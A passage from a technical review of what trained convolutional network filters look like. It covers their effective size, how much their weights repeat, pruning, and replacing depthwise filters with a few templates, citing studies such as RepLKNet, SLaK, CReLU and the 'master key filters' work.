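The method itself may also favour compact filters. Taps farther from the centre add faster oscillations to the frequency response, and small networks tend to learn smooth functions more easily than rapidly oscillating ones. The simplest response, the same factor for every frequency, is a single central tap. Grabinski and colleagues tried a larger auxiliary network on MobileNet-v2 and the accuracy barely changed, but this doesn't show whether the filters became wider.

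In another experiment, however, the auxiliary networks did produce wide filters. Multiplying frequencies makes a filter wrap around, so that a tap beyond the right edge of the map lands on the left. To prevent this, the researchers padded both the maps and the filters with zeros. The filters in the third and fourth stages then became larger, but ConvNeXt-tiny's accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet fell from 92% to 83%. When they padded only the maps, a ResNet-18 kept its accuracy and its small filters, so wrapping around doesn't seem to be the reason the filters stay small.

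### Learning the size along with the weights

In *FlexConv*, Romero, Bruintjes and colleagues (2021) made filter size trainable. A small network generates a weight for every position, and the filter multiplies these weights by a Gaussian mask, which is 1 at its centre and falls towards zero around it. Training adjusts the centre and width of the mask separately in each direction, so a filter can grow or shrink without changing the number of trainable parameters.

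They compared several kinds of filter in a network without internal pooling layers, which would normally shrink the feature maps. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Filters | Weights in the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3, ordinary weights | 0.17 million | 89.5% |
| 33×33, ordinary weights | 20.0 million | 78.0% |
| As wide as the image, generated without a mask | 0.67 million | 86.8% |
| Learned size | 0.67 million | 92.2% |

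The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they have the same number of weights. Confining the filters raised accuracy by more than five percentage points, although the network without masks could in principle have learned zeros far from the centre. Romero and colleagues suggest that a network wastes part of its capacity learning those zeros.

The learned masks were very small in the early layers and grew with depth. Grabinski and colleagues saw no such growth in ResNet-50, but the two results are compatible. An ordinary ResNet shrinks a 224×224 image to a 7×7 map by the last stage, so neighbouring taps there are 32 pixels apart in the original image. In a network without this shrinkage, the filters have to widen to cover the same area.

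A learned size may not be the size the task requires. Romero and colleagues started with small masks because these had worked better in preliminary runs. They also penalised filters with detail too fine for the image resolution. When they included the mask in this penalty, training could reduce the penalty by widening the mask, which favoured larger filters regardless of the task. They left the mask out by default.

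### What wider windows do for accuracy

If most filters stay within 9×9, a 31×31 window should add little. On ImageNet this is roughly true, but other tasks benefit more. Ding and colleagues trained RepLKNet with different windows and then adapted it to ADE20K, a segmentation dataset with 150 categories. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over categories and given in percent:

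| Windows in the four stages | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K score |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 throughout | 82.11 | 46.05 |
| 7×7 throughout | 82.73 | 48.05 |
| 13×13 throughout | 83.02 | 48.35 |
| 31×31, 29×29, 27×27, 13×13 | 83.07 | 49.17 |

Segmentation gained three times as many points as classification. Both made about two-thirds of their gain from 3×3 to 7×7, but segmentation kept improving beyond 13×13, where classification had nearly stopped improving.

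The evidence for object detection is less direct because the networks compared differ in more than window size. On the COCO dataset, a detector based on RepLKNet scored 47.0, and one based on a ResNeXt with 3×3 filters scored 42.6. With another type of detector, RepLKNet scored 52.2 and the Swin Transformer 51.9.

Ding and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the effective receptive field, the part of the image that noticeably influences an output, which is usually much smaller than the full receptive field. According to the theory they cite, the effective field grows in proportion to K√L, where K is the window width and L the number of layers. We can see why by measuring a filter's spread as the variance of its weights' positions. A row of K equal weights has a variance of (K² − 1)/12, and the variances add up when we stack filters with positive weights. A row of 31 equal weights has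 a variance of 80, and a row of three has 2/3. Stacking 15 three-tap layers is enough to reach every pixel that the 31-tap filter covers, but spreading the weight as widely takes 120.

This assumes that the layers don't shrink the map and have no shortcuts, which are connections that add a layer's input to a later output. Ding and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel influenced the centre of the last feature map in real networks. In a ResNet-101 with 3×3 filters, 99% of the influence came from a central area covering less than a quarter of the image. In RepLKNet, with 31×31 filters, the area that contributed 99% covered 98.6% of the image. But they added up logarithms of the influence, which gives faint influences more weight.

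Simply enlarging a window can lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-tiny on ImageNet with several large-window designs and obtained these accuracies:

| Largest window | Enlarged directly | With a parallel 5×5 filter | Strips and a parallel 5×5 filter | Sparse strips in a wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 81.0 | – | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| 31×31 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| 51×51 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
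| 61×61 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.5 |

The parallel 5×5 filter comes from RepLKNet. During training, the layer adds its output to that of the large filter. Afterwards, the designer can add the small filter's weights to the centre of the large one and discard the small filter. A network with directly enlarged filters could compute the same function as the merged network, so the difference of about a percentage point comes from training. In RepLKNet's largest version, which Ding and colleagues trained on 73 million images, the parallel filter helped by less than 0.1 points, so the difficulty in training may be largely due to limited data.

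Shortcuts matter more when filters are large. Ding and colleagues replaced the 3×3 filters in MobileNet-v2 with 13×13 ones. Accuracy rose from 71.76% to 72.53% in the network with shortcuts but fell from 68.67% to 53.98% in the network without them. Ding and colleagues suggest that a network without shortcuts has trouble keeping local detail when its filters are large.

### Many distant weights or a few?

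Large windows might help because they contain hundreds of distant weights, or because a few distant weights are enough to bring in context. Dilated filters span a large area with few weights, but the following comparison doesn't establish how many distant weights are necessary. A 3×3 filter with dilation 4 spans 9×9 pixels. When Ding and colleagues used such filters throughout MobileNet-v2, accuracy was only 57.23%, compared with 72.67% for full 9×9 filters. Ordinary 3×3 filters reach 71.76%, so the drop came mainly from losing the nearby weights.

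A better test is to learn the tap positions during training. *Dilated convolution with learnable spacings* (2021) does this for filters with a few non-zero taps, learning the positions along with the weights. Whole-number positions have no gradient, so the method allows fractional ones and splits each tap's weight between neighbouring pixels. In one dimension, a tap of weight 1 at position 2.3 becomes 0.7 at position 2 and 0.3 at position 3, and both values change smoothly as the tap moves. Replacing ConvNeXt's 7×7 filters with these sparse ones raised its accuracy on ImageNet and other typical tasks without adding weights, whereas ordinary dilation did poorly. In a follow-up with the same main title, Khalfaoui-Hassani, Pellegrini and Masquelier (2023) improved the accuracy further by spreading each tap over more pixels with a Gaussian.

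SLaK's strips also leave out most of the window. A 51×5 strip and a 5×51 strip together have 510 taps, about a fifth of the 2,601 in a full 51×51 filter. Liu and colleagues found that the strips did slightly better than the full window at this size, but *PeLK* (2024) compared the two in the same SLaK framework and found that full windows did consistently better. The designs in the ConvNeXt table differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the differences may depend on details of training.

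In SLaK, 40% of the remaining weights are zero, and training repeatedly removes the smallest weights and tries new ones elsewhere. This doesn't show that 40% of the distant taps are superfluous. At the original width, removing the weights lowered the accuracy of the network with 51×51 windows from 81.5% to 80.5%, and Liu and colleagues made up the loss by making the network 1.3 times as wide. Most of the removed weights must also have been outside the strips, because about 13 million were removed and, by my count of the channels, the strips contain only about 2.4 million.

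*PeLK* keeps all the taps but lets distant ones share weights. Each central tap has its own weight, and farther out, larger and larger blocks of taps share one. *PeLK* reports that this removes over 90% of a large filter's free weights. The filter still covers the whole window, but it can't represent fine detail far from the centre.

The extreme case is a filter with a single tap, which only shifts its input. *Attention Based Pruning for Shift Networks* (2019) describes a shift layer as a convolution with every filter pruned to one tap. In *Shift* (2017), the shifts are fixed and need no weights, and pointwise convolutions combine the shifted channels. Such a network can still take derivatives. If two channels hold the same map and the layer shifts one by a pixel, a pointwise convolution can subtract one from the other, which amounts to the filter [−1, +1]. These shifts stay within small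 windows, so they don't show how many distant taps a 31×31 filter needs. The learned positions are the best evidence that a few are enough, provided the network keeps its local detail.

### Where the weight lies inside a window

Ding and colleagues also examined trained 13×13 filters from the last stage of MobileNet-v2. They summed the absolute weights at each position across all channels. The total was largest at the centre and generally fell with distance from it, but totals were higher along the central row and column than elsewhere. The pattern also appeared in networks trained without a parallel 3×3 filter, so the parallel filter did not create it.

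The choice of layer may explain part of the pattern. The feature map there is only 7×7, so much of a 13×13 window falls on zero padding. A tap i columns and j rows from the centre falls on the map at (7 − |i|)(7 − |j|) of the 49 output positions, which is all 49 for the central tap and only one for a corner tap. A tap three steps along the central row falls on the map at 28 positions, but a tap two steps across and two down falls on it at only 25, even though it is nearer to the centre. Taps on the cross therefore receive more training signal than their distance alone would suggest, whatever the task.

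The same cross appears in 3×3 filters, and ACNet, a 2019 design, was built to strengthen it. Padding can't explain the cross at this size, because even a corner tap lands on a 32×32 map at 94% of the positions. Distance probably plays a role, since the corners are 1.4 pixels from the centre and the other outer taps are one pixel away. Several minimal filters also lie entirely on the cross, including the horizontal and vertical differences and the five-point Laplacian. The recurring ConvNeXt filters that Lindeberg and colleagues analysed in 2025 also line up with the horizontal and vertical directions.

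*PFGNet* (2026), a network for predicting the next frames of a video, uses windows of 9×9, 15×15 and 31×31. It builds each from a horizontal and a vertical strip, so the largest needs 62 weights instead of 961, and subtracts the output of a 3×3 filter. The paper describes large filters as low-pass, meaning that they keep slow variations and remove fine detail. A large window makes this possible but does not guarantee it, since a 31×31 filter whose only nonzero weight is at the center passes every frequency equally.

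*Dual-Kernel Adapter* (2026), which describes an add-on for analysing medical images when data is scarce, reports the frequency content of trained kernels. On a scale where 1 is the highest frequency, the average frequency was 0.618 for 5×5 kernels and 0.503 for 51×51 kernels, and 90% of the energy lay below 0.924 and 0.904 respectively. The paper presents the lower values as evidence that large kernels capture global context. However, they are very close to the 0.5 and 0.9 that a flat spectrum would give if the calculation averages the energy at each frequency over all directions, as is common. A kernel that averaged smoothly over 51 pixels would have nearly all its energy near zero frequency. Kernels with a single nonzero weight have a flat spectrum, and random weights have one on average. The 51×51 kernels may therefore be very compact, or may still consist largely of their random starting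 values. Comparing them with their starting weights would distinguish the two.

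## How much do the weights of trained filters repeat one another?

The weights of trained filters can be redundant in several senses. Some weights may be predictable from others in the same filter. Two filters in a layer may have the same shape (shape redundancy). Removing or replacing some of a network's weights may also leave it working just as well (functional redundancy). A layer can be highly redundant in one sense but not in another. For example, the two 3×3 filters in the smallest Game of Life network are nearly identical, but the network needs both.

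### Separable filters

The Sobel filter's nine weights are the products of the column [1, 2, 1] and the row [−1, 0, 1], so six numbers determine them all. Doubling the column and halving the row gives the same filter, so only five of the six numbers are free. A filter that factors like this is separable. In a K×K window, a separable filter has 2K − 1 free numbers, which is 13 instead of 49 for a 7×7 window. Applying the column and the row one after the other takes 2K multiplications per pixel instead of K².

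Most filters aren't exactly separable, but the singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any filter as a sum of separable ones:

W = s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a column and each vᵀ is a row, all of unit length. The columns are perpendicular to one another, as are the rows. The singular values s₁, s₂ and so on give the strength of each term, in decreasing order. The number of non-zero singular values is the filter's rank. Sobel's filter has rank 1, and its non-zero singular value is √12. For a filter of higher rank, keeping only the first r terms gives the closest approximation of rank r, measured by the sum of squared differences.

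The five-point Laplacian has rank 2, with singular values of 4.45 and 0.45. The first term accounts for 99% of the sum of squared weights, and on its own it gives the filter

```
-0.20   0.91  -0.20
 0.91  -4.04   0.91
-0.20   0.91  -0.20
```

This looks like a good copy of the Laplacian, but its weights sum to about −1.2 instead of 0, so unlike the Laplacian it responds to uniform brightness. A small error in the weights can cause a large error in the output if it changes the response to a pattern that is common in images.

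### Low-rank layers

In the 2010s, researchers used approximations of this kind to speed up trained networks. In *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks with Low Rank Expansions* (2014), Jaderberg, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied them to a four-layer network that recognises single letters and digits in photographs. Its spatial filters are 8×8 or 9×9, and its second layer alone has 6,144. In one scheme, they approximated all the filters in a layer as weighted sums of a few separable ones. In another, they replaced the layer with a layer of vertical strips followed by a layer of horizontal strips. They made the network 2.5 times as fast with no loss of accuracy, and 4.5 times as fast with a loss of less than 1%.

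They could fit the strips either to the original weights or to the layer's outputs on training images. Fitting the outputs avoids the problem with the Laplacian, because an error in the weights then counts in proportion to how much it changes those outputs.

This method reduces the number of weights more when the windows are large. For K×K windows, a layer with C input channels and C output channels has K²C² weights. Replacing it with vertical and horizontal strips, with C channels between them, takes 2KC² weights. That is 4.5 times fewer for 9×9 windows, but only 1.5 times fewer for the 3×3 windows that later became standard.

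Denton, Zaremba and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation*, found a different kind of repetition in the first layer of an ImageNet classifier. Each filter's red, green and blue 7×7 kernels are often close to scaled copies of a single pattern, so one pattern and three colour coefficients can approximate all 147 weights. In the second layer, they grouped similar channels and approximated each group. They found that also making the spatial patterns separable gained little. They doubled the speed of the convolutional layers while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, with some retraining of the later layers.

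Both studies started from trained networks, whereas *Training CNNs with Low-Rank Filters for Efficient Image Classification* (2015) describes networks that have strip-shaped filters from the start and learn them together with the weights that combine them.

### Predicting weights from their neighbours

A filter that isn't separable may still be predictable if its weights vary smoothly across the window. Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, tested how many weights a network needs to learn individually. They chose positions in the window at random, using the same positions for every channel, and trained only the weights at those positions. A formula called kernel ridge regression filled in the rest (here "kernel" means a measure of similarity, not a filter):

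w = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹w_α

The list w_α contains the learned weights, K contains the similarities between their positions, and k contains the similarities between those positions and the positions whose weights are to be predicted. The constant λ makes the prediction less sensitive to individual weights. For image filters, the similarity of two positions at a distance d is exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

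With σ = 1 pixel and λ = 0, the formula predicts an unknown tap from the known taps on either side, a and b. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of one pixel and 0.14 at two, so the prediction is 0.61·(a + b)/1.14, or about 0.53·(a + b). If the known taps are 0.4 and 0.5, the formula predicts 0.48, which is sensible for a smooth filter. But it predicts 1.07 for the middle tap of the second derivative filter [1, −2, 1], where the true value is −2.

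In their best case, Denil and colleagues predicted more than 95% of a network's weights without losing accuracy. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they learned 25% of the weights and predicted the other 75%, with a negligible effect on accuracy. That network had 8×8 windows in its first two layers and 5×5 windows in its third, and weights can vary more smoothly across these than across 3×3 windows. The method also predicted weights in a fully connected layer, so we can't tell from the 25% how many filter weights the network needed.

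The formula was in place during training, so training could adjust the learned weights until the completed filters worked well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that we could delete three-quarters of an ordinary network's weights and recover them from the rest. Denil and colleagues show the formula reconstructing a few ordinary trained filters from a random subset of their weights, but the accuracy figures they report come from networks trained with the formula. A theoretical paper, *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026), notes that the predictors and the chosen positions depend on the task, and that the method has no general guarantee.

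### What 1.4 billion filters have in common

For *CNN Filter DB* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper collected more than 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 trained networks to see how filters repeat across layers and networks. The networks covered 11 tasks and 71 datasets, although more than half were ImageNet classifiers.

Gavrikov and Keuper treated each filter as a list of nine numbers and applied principal component analysis. This describes every filter in a layer as the layer's average filter plus a combination of nine patterns, ordered by how much of the variance they account for. If pattern i accounts for a share a_i, the entropy of the layer is

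H = −Σ a_i·log₁₀ a_i

The entropy is 0 if a single pattern accounts for all the variation. With m equally strong patterns it is log₁₀ m, so the maximum is log₁₀ 9, or 0.95. The average over all layers was 0.69, which corresponds to 4.9 equally strong patterns. Entropy fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, or from about 5.6 patterns to 3.2.

Every 3×3 filter can be written as a combination of the same nine patterns, because it has nine weights. This is true even of all 262,144 filters in a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels. Storing nine coefficients per filter instead of nine weights saves no space, but if three patterns were enough, each filter would need only three coefficients.

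The second measure, sparsity, is the share of a layer's filters whose nine weights are all close to zero. It averaged 12%, but it was below 1% in more than half the layers and above 50% in about a tenth. Gavrikov and Keuper argue that these filters produce almost empty feature maps that a network does not need. This is safe to assume only when the same kernel tensor also contains larger filters. In networks that rescale each output channel after the convolution, a kernel tensor made up entirely of tiny filters can affect the result as much as any other.

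Gavrikov and Keuper call a layer degenerate if most of its filters are close to zero, if they nearly all have the same shape, or if they look random. Random filters have an entropy close to the maximum, so high entropy alone doesn't mean a layer has learned varied patterns.

Degeneration seems to occur when a network is too large for its task. The researchers trained standard networks on simple datasets of small images, on which even the smallest networks had nearly perfect results. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these networks had more near-zero filters than ImageNet classifiers, and the entropy of their deepest layers fell almost to zero. The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which has as many images but ten times as many classes. The networks and training settings were identical, so the easier task probably explains the difference.

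Apart from degenerate layers, the filters were similar across tasks and datasets. Gavrikov and Keuper compared groups of networks by how often each pattern appeared at each strength. Networks for classification, segmentation and object detection had similar distributions, which is unsurprising because the last two usually contain a classification network. The main exception was discriminators, which learn to tell generated images from real ones. Their filters looked almost random. Networks for medical images also differed, mainly because many filters in their later layers were close to zero.

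Layers differed more the farther apart they were in depth, and the last tenth of the layers was the most distinctive. The first and last layers of classifiers varied considerably from one network to another, whereas object detectors varied mainly in their first layers. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), an earlier study by the same researchers with 524 million filters, had found larger differences between tasks. It also found that the range of the weights tends to shrink with depth.

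None of these statistics depend on which channels a filter connects. If we shuffled all the filters in a layer, its entropy and sparsity would stay the same, but the network would almost certainly stop working. Two networks with similar filter statistics may therefore compute quite different things.

### Pairs of opposite sign

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, noticed that many kernel tensors in AlexNet's first layer are close to the negative of another tensor in that layer. For each tensor, they found the lowest cosine similarity to any other in the same layer, where −1 means an exact negative. These similarities were much more negative in the first layer than for random weights, but moved towards zero in deeper layers.

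A ReLU makes such pairs useful. Take the two-tap derivative and its negative on the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0:

| Filter | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| [1, −1] | 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The first filter loses the right edge of the bright strip, and the second recovers it. Subtracting the second output from the first gives the full derivative, and adding them gives its absolute value. Although the second filter's weights can be predicted entirely from the first's, its output after the ReLU can't be predicted from the first's output.

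Shang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the need for pairs. Their activation function, CReLU, applies a ReLU to each filter response and another to its negative, and outputs both results. When they used it in the first four layers of an ImageNet classifier, the pairs disappeared, and the kernel tensors were no more opposed to one another than random ones.

Because CReLU produces two outputs per kernel tensor, a layer needs only half as many kernel tensors for the same number of output channels. This gave the following test errors:

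| Dataset | With ReLU | With CReLU and half the kernel tensors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.17% (1.4 million weights) | 8.37% (0.7 million) |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.30% (1.4 million) | 33.68% (0.7 million) |
| ImageNet | 41.81% (9.4 million) | 40.93% (4.7 million) |

The networks also needed the sign of each response. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which treats rising and falling edges alike, helped slightly in the first four layers of the ImageNet network but raised the error to 43.33% when used in the first nine.

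### Same shape, different channels

Filters with the same shape may do different work because they act on different channels. Suppose a kernel tensor contains the filter [−1, 1] for both the red and the green channel. Removing the green copy would lose every edge that appears only in green. Some of the arithmetic is redundant, though. If the filter for channel c is a_c times a shared pattern s, then

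Σ a_c·(s ∗ z_c) = s ∗ (Σ a_c·z_c)

where z_c is the input channel and ∗ means applying the filter. We can mix the channels first and apply the pattern once, but we still need a separate coefficient a_c for each channel.

Jaderberg and colleagues found this in their character network. A single set of separable patterns shared by all the input channels worked as well as a separate set for each channel. They still used separate coefficients to combine the patterns for each pair of input and output channels.

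Even whole kernel tensors that are linearly dependent can each be useful. If two kernel tensors give responses a and b, a third tensor equal to their sum gives a + b. Without a ReLU, the next layer could calculate a + b from the first two responses. With a ReLU, responses of 2, −1 and 1 become 2, 0 and 1, so the third output is no longer the sum of the first two.

Kahatapitiya and Rodrigo (2019), in *Exploiting the Redundancy in Convolutional Filters for Parameter Reduction*, used this idea to reduce the number of weights. They typically train half of a layer's kernel tensors directly, with a penalty that keeps them dissimilar, and build the other half as learned combinations of the first. A 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels then has 19,456 trainable weights instead of 36,864. On average, this removed almost half of a network's weights while keeping accuracy similar. Removing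 the second half reduced performance considerably, so these kernel tensors were useful even though their weights added little information.

### Unlike kernels, similar feature maps

Two filters can have very different weights and still produce almost the same feature map. For example, the single-tap filters [1, 0] and [0, 1] have a cosine similarity of 0, but their outputs are the same image shifted by one pixel. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, so do the two outputs. Filters with similar weights can also produce different outputs. The filters [−1, 0, 1] and [−0.8, 0.2, 1.2] have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but in a uniform area of brightness 10 the first gives 0 and the second gives 6.

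Belmekki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general relation for a one-dimensional input x and filters p and q with N taps. With enough zero padding, the inner product of the two feature maps is

⟨F₁, F₂⟩ = Σ_n r_pq(n)·r_xx(n), for n from −(N − 1) to N − 1

where r_pq(n) = Σ_m p_m·q_{m+n} compares one filter with a shifted copy of the other, and r_xx(n) does the same for the input and itself. Making the filters orthogonal, so that their inner product is 0, removes only the term with n = 0. The others remain, and they can be large when neighbouring pixels are similar.

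To test whether filter similarity and feature-map similarity are related, Belmekki and colleagues adjusted pairs of random filters until they were nearly orthogonal and measured the similarity of the feature maps before and after. With three-tap filters, feature-map similarity fell in 92% of runs with one training method and 68% with another. With nine taps, the figures were 82% and 61%. In the remaining runs it rose, sometimes by a large factor. They conclude that the two similarities are unrelated, but their average correlations, between 0.25 and 0.67, suggest a weak and unreliable relationship.

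They then proposed reducing the sum of r_pq(n)² over all shifts. Doing this before training raised the accuracy of their small CIFAR-10 classifier from 74.7% to 79.2%, and that of a network with twice as many channels from 76.9% to 82.3%. The method can also shrink the weights, so these gains don't on their own show that similar feature maps are wasteful. The values r_pq(n) are the coefficients of a product of two polynomials, one for each filter, and such a product is zero only if one of the polynomials is. The sum can therefore reach zero only if one of the filters is zero. Otherwise, shrinking the weights always lowers it. These networks rescale each layer's output, so smaller starting weights make each training step larger relative to the weights. That alone might explain some of the improvement.

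### How much can pruning remove?

Pruning removes weights, filters or whole channels from a network, usually followed by some retraining. Measuring how much accuracy is left tests functional redundancy more directly than any comparison of shapes. Some methods remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, while others estimate how much each weight affects the output. The results can differ because a small weight may multiply a large input.

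The clearest case of repetition is two filters with identical kernel tensors and biases. Their output channels are also identical, so we can delete one filter and add its outgoing weights to those of the other without changing the network's output. According to Belmekki and colleagues, a 2021 method called Centripetal SGD forces some filters to become identical during training so that they can be removed afterwards with minimal loss. Each filter in an identical pair is redundant only while the other remains, so deleting both can ruin the network.

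In 2015, Song Han and colleagues removed 89% of AlexNet's weights with almost no loss of accuracy, but we can learn little about filters from this early result because most of the removed weights were in fully connected layers. Shang and colleagues list the pruned network with 6.7 million weights instead of 61 million, and an ImageNet error of 42.77% compared with 42.6% for the original. AlexNet's convolutional layers contain only about 2.3 million weights, and nearly all the rest are in its fully connected layers, so at least 52 million of the 54 million removed weights must have come from there.

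How much can be pruned also depends on how wasteful the original design was, so we can't use a pruning percentage from one network to work out how much we could remove from another. Shang and colleagues' baseline has no fully connected layers and reaches an error of 41.81% with 9.4 million weights, without any pruning. In SLaK, the network with 51×51 windows, removing 40% of the weights lowered accuracy by a percentage point.

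### Is redundancy wasteful?

Redundant weights take up memory and computing time, and the compression results show that a trained network can often work without many of them. CReLU is the strongest evidence that some redundancy is waste, since it halved the number of weights and lowered the error. It worked because Shang and colleagues had identified what the repeated filters did and found a more efficient way to do it.

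A network may still need extra weights during training, even if we can remove them afterwards. Denton and colleagues write that redundancy seems necessary to overcome the difficulty of optimisation, although they cite earlier work for this and did not test it. Denil and colleagues found that factoring a weight matrix into two smaller ones and learning both gave worse results than learning the full matrix. In the Game of Life, training rarely succeeded with the smallest ReLU network but often did with a wider one.

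*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why redundancy might also help a network generalise to new examples. Suppose a string of C random bits describes a function, and everything after an end marker is ignored. With C = 10, a function whose description takes 3 bits, including the marker, matches 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 strings, while one that takes 8 bits matches only 4. Choosing strings at random until one fits the data therefore favours simple functions. Increasing C doesn't change these proportions, so longer strings don't require more data. Without the ignored bits, every function would have one string and the preference would disappear. The argument applies to random search, and gradient descent may behave differently.

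The idea that repeated filters make a network robust has less support. Gavrikov and Keuper compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with ones trained to withstand small image changes designed to mislead them. The robust networks had more varied filters at every depth and almost none close to zero in their deeper layers. This doesn't prove that varied filters cause robustness, because robust training is a harder task, and the CIFAR results suggest that harder tasks leave fewer filters unused.

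## Can a few simple filters replace the learned ones?

A direct test of redundancy is to replace a network's learned filters with a few simple ones and measure how much accuracy remains. Without retraining, the network stays accurate only if the new filters do nearly the same job as the old ones. If researchers train the rest of the network around the new filters, high accuracy shows only that a network can work with them. Both kinds of experiment have been run, mostly on depthwise networks, and the results vary widely.

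### Clusters of depthwise filters

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) inspected filters from 15 families of ImageNet classifiers. They saw no structure in the filters of ordinary convolutions, but depthwise filters repeated a few shapes, even in the deepest layers. To sort these shapes, they trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an input into a short code and the other reconstructs the input from that code. The input was a 7×7 filter with its mean subtracted and its length scaled to 1, and the code was a single number between 0 and 1. They used more than a million filters and trained a separate autoencoder for 5×5 filters.

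Because the code is a single number, the researchers could run through all the reconstructions in order, from 0 to 1, and label the ten most common shapes by hand. Some resemble a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell-shaped filter minus a wider one, with a positive centre and a weakly negative surround. Neuroscientists have used this function since the 1960s to describe cells in the retina. Others resemble its first derivatives or, more rarely, its second derivatives. The rest are crosses, with large weights along the central row and column.

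In ConvNeXt V2, a revised version of ConvNeXt, crosses become more common with depth and make up almost all the recognised filters in the last layer. Babaiee and colleagues don't know why. The last layer's feature map is only 7×7, so zero padding may contribute, as it may for the 13×13 filters in MobileNet-v2.

A filter counted as matched if its cosine similarity to some reconstruction was above 0.7. This is a loose test, because at a similarity of 0.7 the reconstruction accounts for 49% (0.7²) of the filter's squared weights after subtracting the mean. The matches are not chance, since two random 7×7 filters typically have a similarity of about 0.14, but a matched filter may still differ a lot from the shape it is matched to. The reconstructions also come from the autoencoder, not a formula, so a match doesn't show that a filter is a Gaussian derivative.

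| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Filters matched |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

Babaiee and colleagues write that more accurate models generally had more matching filters, and suggest a link between the shapes and a network's ability to generalise. But the order is reversed within ConvNeXt V2, where the most accurate network had the fewest matches. Training on a larger version of ImageNet raised the share of matching filters at every size in their table, to 92.4% for the Huge model. One possible explanation for both results is that large networks have more filters than the data can shape.

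The method worked less well for small windows. Many networks with 5×5 filters also had solid squares, which lay in a corner of the window instead of at the centre. The autoencoder did not fit 3×3 filters well, so the researchers sorted those into ten groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. The groups for MobileNetV3 included centred blobs and first derivatives. But k-means divides any data into as many groups as requested, so the number ten has no significance.

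### Cutting the set to eight

If so many filters resemble a few shapes, a network may not need thousands of different ones. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, tested this by replacing every depthwise filter f in a trained network with a·t + b, where t is a template and a and b are numbers chosen to match f as closely as possible. For example, with the template [−1, 0, 1], the closest match to the filter [−0.2, 0.2, 0.9] is [−0.25, 0.3, 0.85], where a = 0.55 and b = 0.3. Since a can be negative, one template covers both a shape and its opposite.

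The researchers began with 50 templates, taken at even intervals from the autoencoder's code. At each step they left out each remaining template in turn, replaced all 6,624 filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest matches among the others, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They then discarded the template whose removal reduced accuracy the least. Going from 50 templates to 8 takes 1,239 measurements. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten templates were left, and the curve bent sharply at around eight. The researchers then sampled new templates close to the ten best and searched again, which produced the final eight, the "master key filters". A search on the smaller ConvNeXt V2 Pico led to a similar set.

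The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent after replacing the filters, with no retraining:

| Templates | ConvNeXt V2 Pico | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filters | 80.3 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| 50, evenly spaced | 75.0 | 75.4 | 84.0 | 79.4 |
| 25, evenly spaced | 72.0 | 66.9 | 80.4 | 78.3 |
| 10, evenly spaced | 23.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 66.3 |
| 8, from the search | 73.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 76.0 |
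| 8 random filters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

ConvNeXt V2 Huge lost only 3.5 points with eight templates, which is impressive given its 49,632 depthwise filters. The random filters are a weak comparison, because even the best of eight random templates typically accounts for less than a tenth of a filter's squared weights. The ten evenly spaced templates are a better comparison because they all have realistic filter shapes. They reduced ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to 1%, so the choice of shapes matters greatly in that model. In HorNet, which has a different design, the same ten templates left 66.3%, and the eight from the search did worse than 25 evenly spaced ones.

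In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the eight templates gave higher accuracy than the 50, although a larger set usually allows closer matches, so the closest match in weights is not always the best replacement. The number eight depends on the procedure, because each filter has to match a single template and a greedy search can miss better combinations. Babaiee and colleagues suggest that optimising the templates directly might reduce the number needed.

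### Modelling the eight filters

Lindeberg worked with Babaiee and Kiasari to describe the eight filters with formulas. Lindeberg and colleagues start from a version of the Gaussian designed for pixels, whose weight at position n is

T(n) = e^(−σ²)·I_n(σ²)

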